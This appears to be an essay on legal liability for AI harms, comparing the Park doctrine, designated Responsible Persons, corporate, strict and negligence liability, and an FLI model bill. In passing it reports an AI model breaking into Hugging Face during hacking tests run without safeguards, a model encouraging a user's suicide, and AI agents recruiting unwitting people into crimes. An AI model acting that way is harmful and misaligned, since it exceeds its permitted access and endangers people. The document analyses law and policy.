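The head of an AI company has the power to prevent many of the harms its models cause, which is a good reason to hold her to the *Park* standard. However, most lawyers who have proposed new rules for AI favor a different approach, and they disagree about whether the officer or the company should answer for a harm and whether "I could not have prevented it" should be a defense.

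### A responsible person for every system

In 2015 an art project gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the case to introduce a harder problem they call Hard AI Crime, in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but nobody can identify a person behind it who was criminally culpable.

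One proposal is to designate a "Responsible Person" for such cases. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. If a company named an individual, it would have to choose an executive, so that it could not make a junior employee the "fall guy". A statute would give the Responsible Person duties of supervision and care, and would make it a crime to breach them negligently or recklessly.

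The main attraction of this proposal is that everyone would know in advance whose job it was to prevent harm. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had not made clear who could stop a test, and a named executive would have had a strong reason to find out. The executive would also have a much better defense than under *Park*, because reasonable care would be enough to avoid liability.

Abbott and Sarch also considered strict liability, particularly if the only penalty were a fine. They had "serious reservations" about it and would use it only as a last resort, partly because no high-profile Hard AI Crime had yet occurred. That reason was fair in 2019 but is weak after July 2026.

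### When the company answers for its machine

An American company is already responsible for crimes that its employees commit on the job and for its benefit. According to Tech Policy Press, law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that an AI system's conduct should likewise count as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by giving an employee's job to software. Under his proposal, courts would infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

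The company's precautions would not affect its guilt, so it could not plead that prevention was impossible. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face break-in, makes a similar proposal. One commenter replied that a dog's owner should pay for the victim's stitches, but that it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The post's author thinks an AI is more like an employee than a dog. But other commenters pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one employee's isolated misconduct, and that they can charge the employee instead.

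Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy advisor, rejects Diamantis's approach partly because it ignores safeguards. In Tech Policy Press in August 2026, he proposed an alternative modeled on a British fraud offense. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organization is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it. It can avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

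Under Slabe's AI offense, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only for internal use. The company, which holds the evidence about its safeguards, would then have to prove that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Nobody would have to decide what a machine intended. But a high threshold would have kept the Hugging Face case out of court, because the damage was small.

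The offense Slabe proposes would apply to companies, not to their officers. As an advisor in Australia, however, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offenses under which an officer can go to prison for up to 25 years if negligence causes a death.

### Paying without fault

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, would make developers pay for harm no matter how careful they were. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares them to someone using dynamite, who must compensate an injured neighbor even after taking reasonable precautions.

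In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that negligence law is too narrow. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have driven a smaller car. Weil expects courts to similarly ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system given how little anyone knows about making it safe. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its system causes has a reason to consider whether to build it.

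The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill in July 2026 called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would apply this rule to disasters, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Ramakrishnan notes that California already bars the autonomy defense in civil suits.

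The bill could cover officers because its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company through day-to-day managerial authority over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. A chief executive would probably qualify and could owe damages personally, but a board member without that authority would not qualify.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes extending strict liability to criminal law, with offenses for developers where the public suffers harm. He worries about AI agents hiring people online who unknowingly carry out parts of a crime.

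### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should remain the basis of civil liability for AI. His main reason is that a general-purpose model benefits many people who never pay its developer. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used accurate information about drug doses to harm himself, it would make the model refuse such questions far too often, and everyone with a good reason to ask would lose out. Under negligence law, the developer pays only if providing the answer was unjustified.

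But he would make it easier for victims to sue. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer carelessness without any other evidence. In a stronger version of this rule, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful, as in the criminal offense Slabe describes.

| Proposal | Who answers for the harm | What defense is left |
|---|---|---|
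| *Park* applied to AI | The officer | Powerlessness, in some courts only after extraordinary care |
| Responsible Person | A designated person or company | Reasonable care |
| AI as employee | The company | None based on precautions |
| Failure to prevent | The company | Reasonable precautions and due diligence, which it must prove |
| Strict civil liability | The developer, and possibly its chief executive | None based on precautions |
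| Negligence | The developer | Reasonable care, including in the decision to release |

### Is it fair to punish a careful person?

In principle, an officer who could not have prevented the violation is not liable under *Park*. The law is less clear about officers who took reasonable but not extraordinary care, because the judges in *DeCoster* did not settle whether prosecutors have to prove negligence.

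The usual justification is that the officer chose the risk and the people her product hurt did not. This is a better argument for making her pay than for sending her to prison. Slabe points out that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. This objection is even stronger when the defendant is a person.

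Slabe's offense requires less care than *Park* but more proof from the defense. Suppose jurors think there is a 40% chance that the accused did everything the law required. Under *Park*, once the officer has raised the defense, that is more than enough reasonable doubt to acquit. Under Slabe's rule, they would have to convict, because the company has not shown that it was probably careful. That may be tolerable for a company facing a fine, but it would be very harsh on an officer facing years in prison.

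Britain faced the same choice with its bankers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament passed a rule that presumed senior managers responsible for breaches in their areas unless they proved they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped the presumption before the new regime began in 2016, so the regulator must prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Each bank must still record which senior manager is responsible for what, much as Abbott and Sarch propose for AI.

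### Does personal risk produce safety or paperwork?

The best argument for making officers personally liable is that a company can lose only what it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that could do $200 billion of damage, and a choice of three safety programs. The last two columns below show what each program would cost its developer on average if the developer were strictly liable, and what each would cost society.

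| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Average cost to the developer | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer would choose the basic program, although it is by far the worst for everyone else. The developer ignores most of the damage because it would go bankrupt long before paying for it.

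Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives better incentives because a careful developer owes nothing. His figures support this if courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, because the developer would then adopt it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Bankruptcy would not keep an executive out of prison, so the threat of prosecution could change her decision where damages would not.

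Whether executives respond to such threats is less certain. In 2020 the Bank of England's regulatory arm reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the British regime for bankers had a positive effect on individual behavior. That is encouraging, but firms have a reason to give their regulator a favorable answer.

Research on workplace safety provides more precise numbers, but for companies rather than officers. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared randomly inspected workplaces in California with similar ones that were not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. In a later study, Johnson found that one press release about a violator improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Ramakrishnan also cites evidence that the harm lawsuits do to companies' reputations deters them more than the money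 they might lose.

None of these studies isolates the effect of prosecuting an officer, but they suggest that publicity and regular inspections can achieve a lot without severe penalties. John Park's $250 fine was unlikely to deter a supermarket president, but lawyers still use his name for the doctrine half a century later.

Personal liability could also easily produce more paperwork. An executive whose defense is "reasonable procedures" has a reason to commission policies, training courses and sign-off forms, whether or not they make the model safer. Juries don't always accept such evidence. In 2018 a British jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery, although it argued that its controls were adequate for its size.

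Negligence suits can also expose what officers decided. Ramakrishnan cites the suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that Sam Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. If the company were liable no matter how careful it had been, the family would have less reason to investigate which account is right.

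In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) expects the law to move away from personal fault in the long run. He thinks AI may lead courts to judge a company as a whole, with its managers' own faults playing a marginal role. That approach would suit a failure to which hundreds of employees each contributed a little. It would suit the decision to restart OpenAI's hacking tests much less, because a particular person presumably made it.

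### Would careful people leave the business?

Liability can drive useful products off the market. Ramakrishnan thinks this has probably happened with vaccines and could happen with medical chatbots. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm it does. Strict civil liability should even favor a careful company over a careless one, because the careful company would pay less for accidents.

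That advantage disappears if the careless company can't pay. A commenter on the forum post predicted that anyone deploying an AI model would set up a separate company to absorb the liability. A developer might also publish its model's parameters to make it harder for victims to prove which model hurt them. The Future of Life Institute's bill is meant to prevent this by making a developer that releases parameters liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

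Criminal liability creates a different problem because it affects who is willing to run an AI company. Suppose that even with every precaution, a company has a 2% chance each year of a violation. Over ten years, its chief executive has an 18% chance of facing at least one. Those odds might deter cautious people and leave the job to people who worry less about risk.

A dependable defense would make this much less likely, but no officer is known to have won with the impossibility defense. A careful executive would have more reason to accept a law that listed her duties and protected her if she carried them out.

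### What follows from immature techniques?

Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the weakness of present safeguards is a reason for strict civil liability. The law already applies strict liability to blasting and nuclear waste, because a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful. It would also spare jurors from working out what reasonable care means from cutting-edge research. But courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical injury and property damage, so it might not cover stolen data.

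Abbott and Sarch doubted that using AI was unusually dangerous, and thought it might soon be unreasonable not to use it in some fields, such as driving. Their argument applies well to a program that drives more safely than people do, but poorly to an agent that a developer trains to break into computers and then tests without its usual safeguards.

Weil has argued more recently that negligence law offers no remedy when a model does something that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, since releasing the model despite a known danger can itself be negligent. He cites a British judge's remark that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot play it without substantial risk. He thinks a developer that said it could do nothing about a serious danger would be inviting punitive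 damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this argument in court. Developers instead claim to have taken reasonable precautions.

Immature techniques are therefore a good excuse for some decisions but not others. If experts disagree about which of two filters works better, a court should be slow to punish an officer for choosing the less effective one. But an officer who knows that both are weak has more reason to restrict the model, monitor it closely or delay its release.

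This supports creating an offense for officers, but not simply by extending *Park*. A statute could require a named executive to have models tested and monitored, to respond to warnings, and to hold a model back when its safeguards are inadequate. Prosecutors would have to prove that the executive neglected one of these duties. The company could still have to pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. Requiring extraordinary care, which no court has defined for AI, is much harder to defend when the penalty is prison.

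### Would prosecutors use it?

Federal policy has recently moved away from strict liability crimes. On May 9, 2025, President Trump signed *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, an order to discourage criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses. The order describes strict liability regulatory crimes as "disfavored" and requires extra review of any new rule that creates one. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), prosecutors should prioritize people who knowingly violate regulations and cause significant harm. *Changes in Approach to Criminal Liability*, by Johnson, Bienvenu and colleagues, explains that the order encourages agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement instead of criminal enforcement.

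The Justice Department also closed its Consumer Protection Branch in 2025 and moved its work elsewhere. The branch had handled many food and drug prosecutions.

A presidential order cannot repeal a statute or overrule *Park*. This order concerns regulations that carry criminal penalties, so it may not cover an offense that Congress writes directly into a statute. A later president may also revoke it. *Key Insights on President Trump's Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement* (Bragg, McQuaid and Reynolds, 2025) notes that the Biden administration revoked a similar order from Trump's first term. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so a new administration could charge an officer for a violation committed under the previous one.

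Even before the order, prosecutors did not always begin with the strict liability offense. They charged Paul Kruse, the former president of the ice cream company Blue Bell, with fraud over his response to a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. The jury could not agree on a verdict in 2022, and the case ended the following year with a plea to a misdemeanor under the food and drug statute and a $100,000 fine. Prosecutors might likewise use a strict liability offense to settle cases against AI executives where they could not prove what the executive knew.
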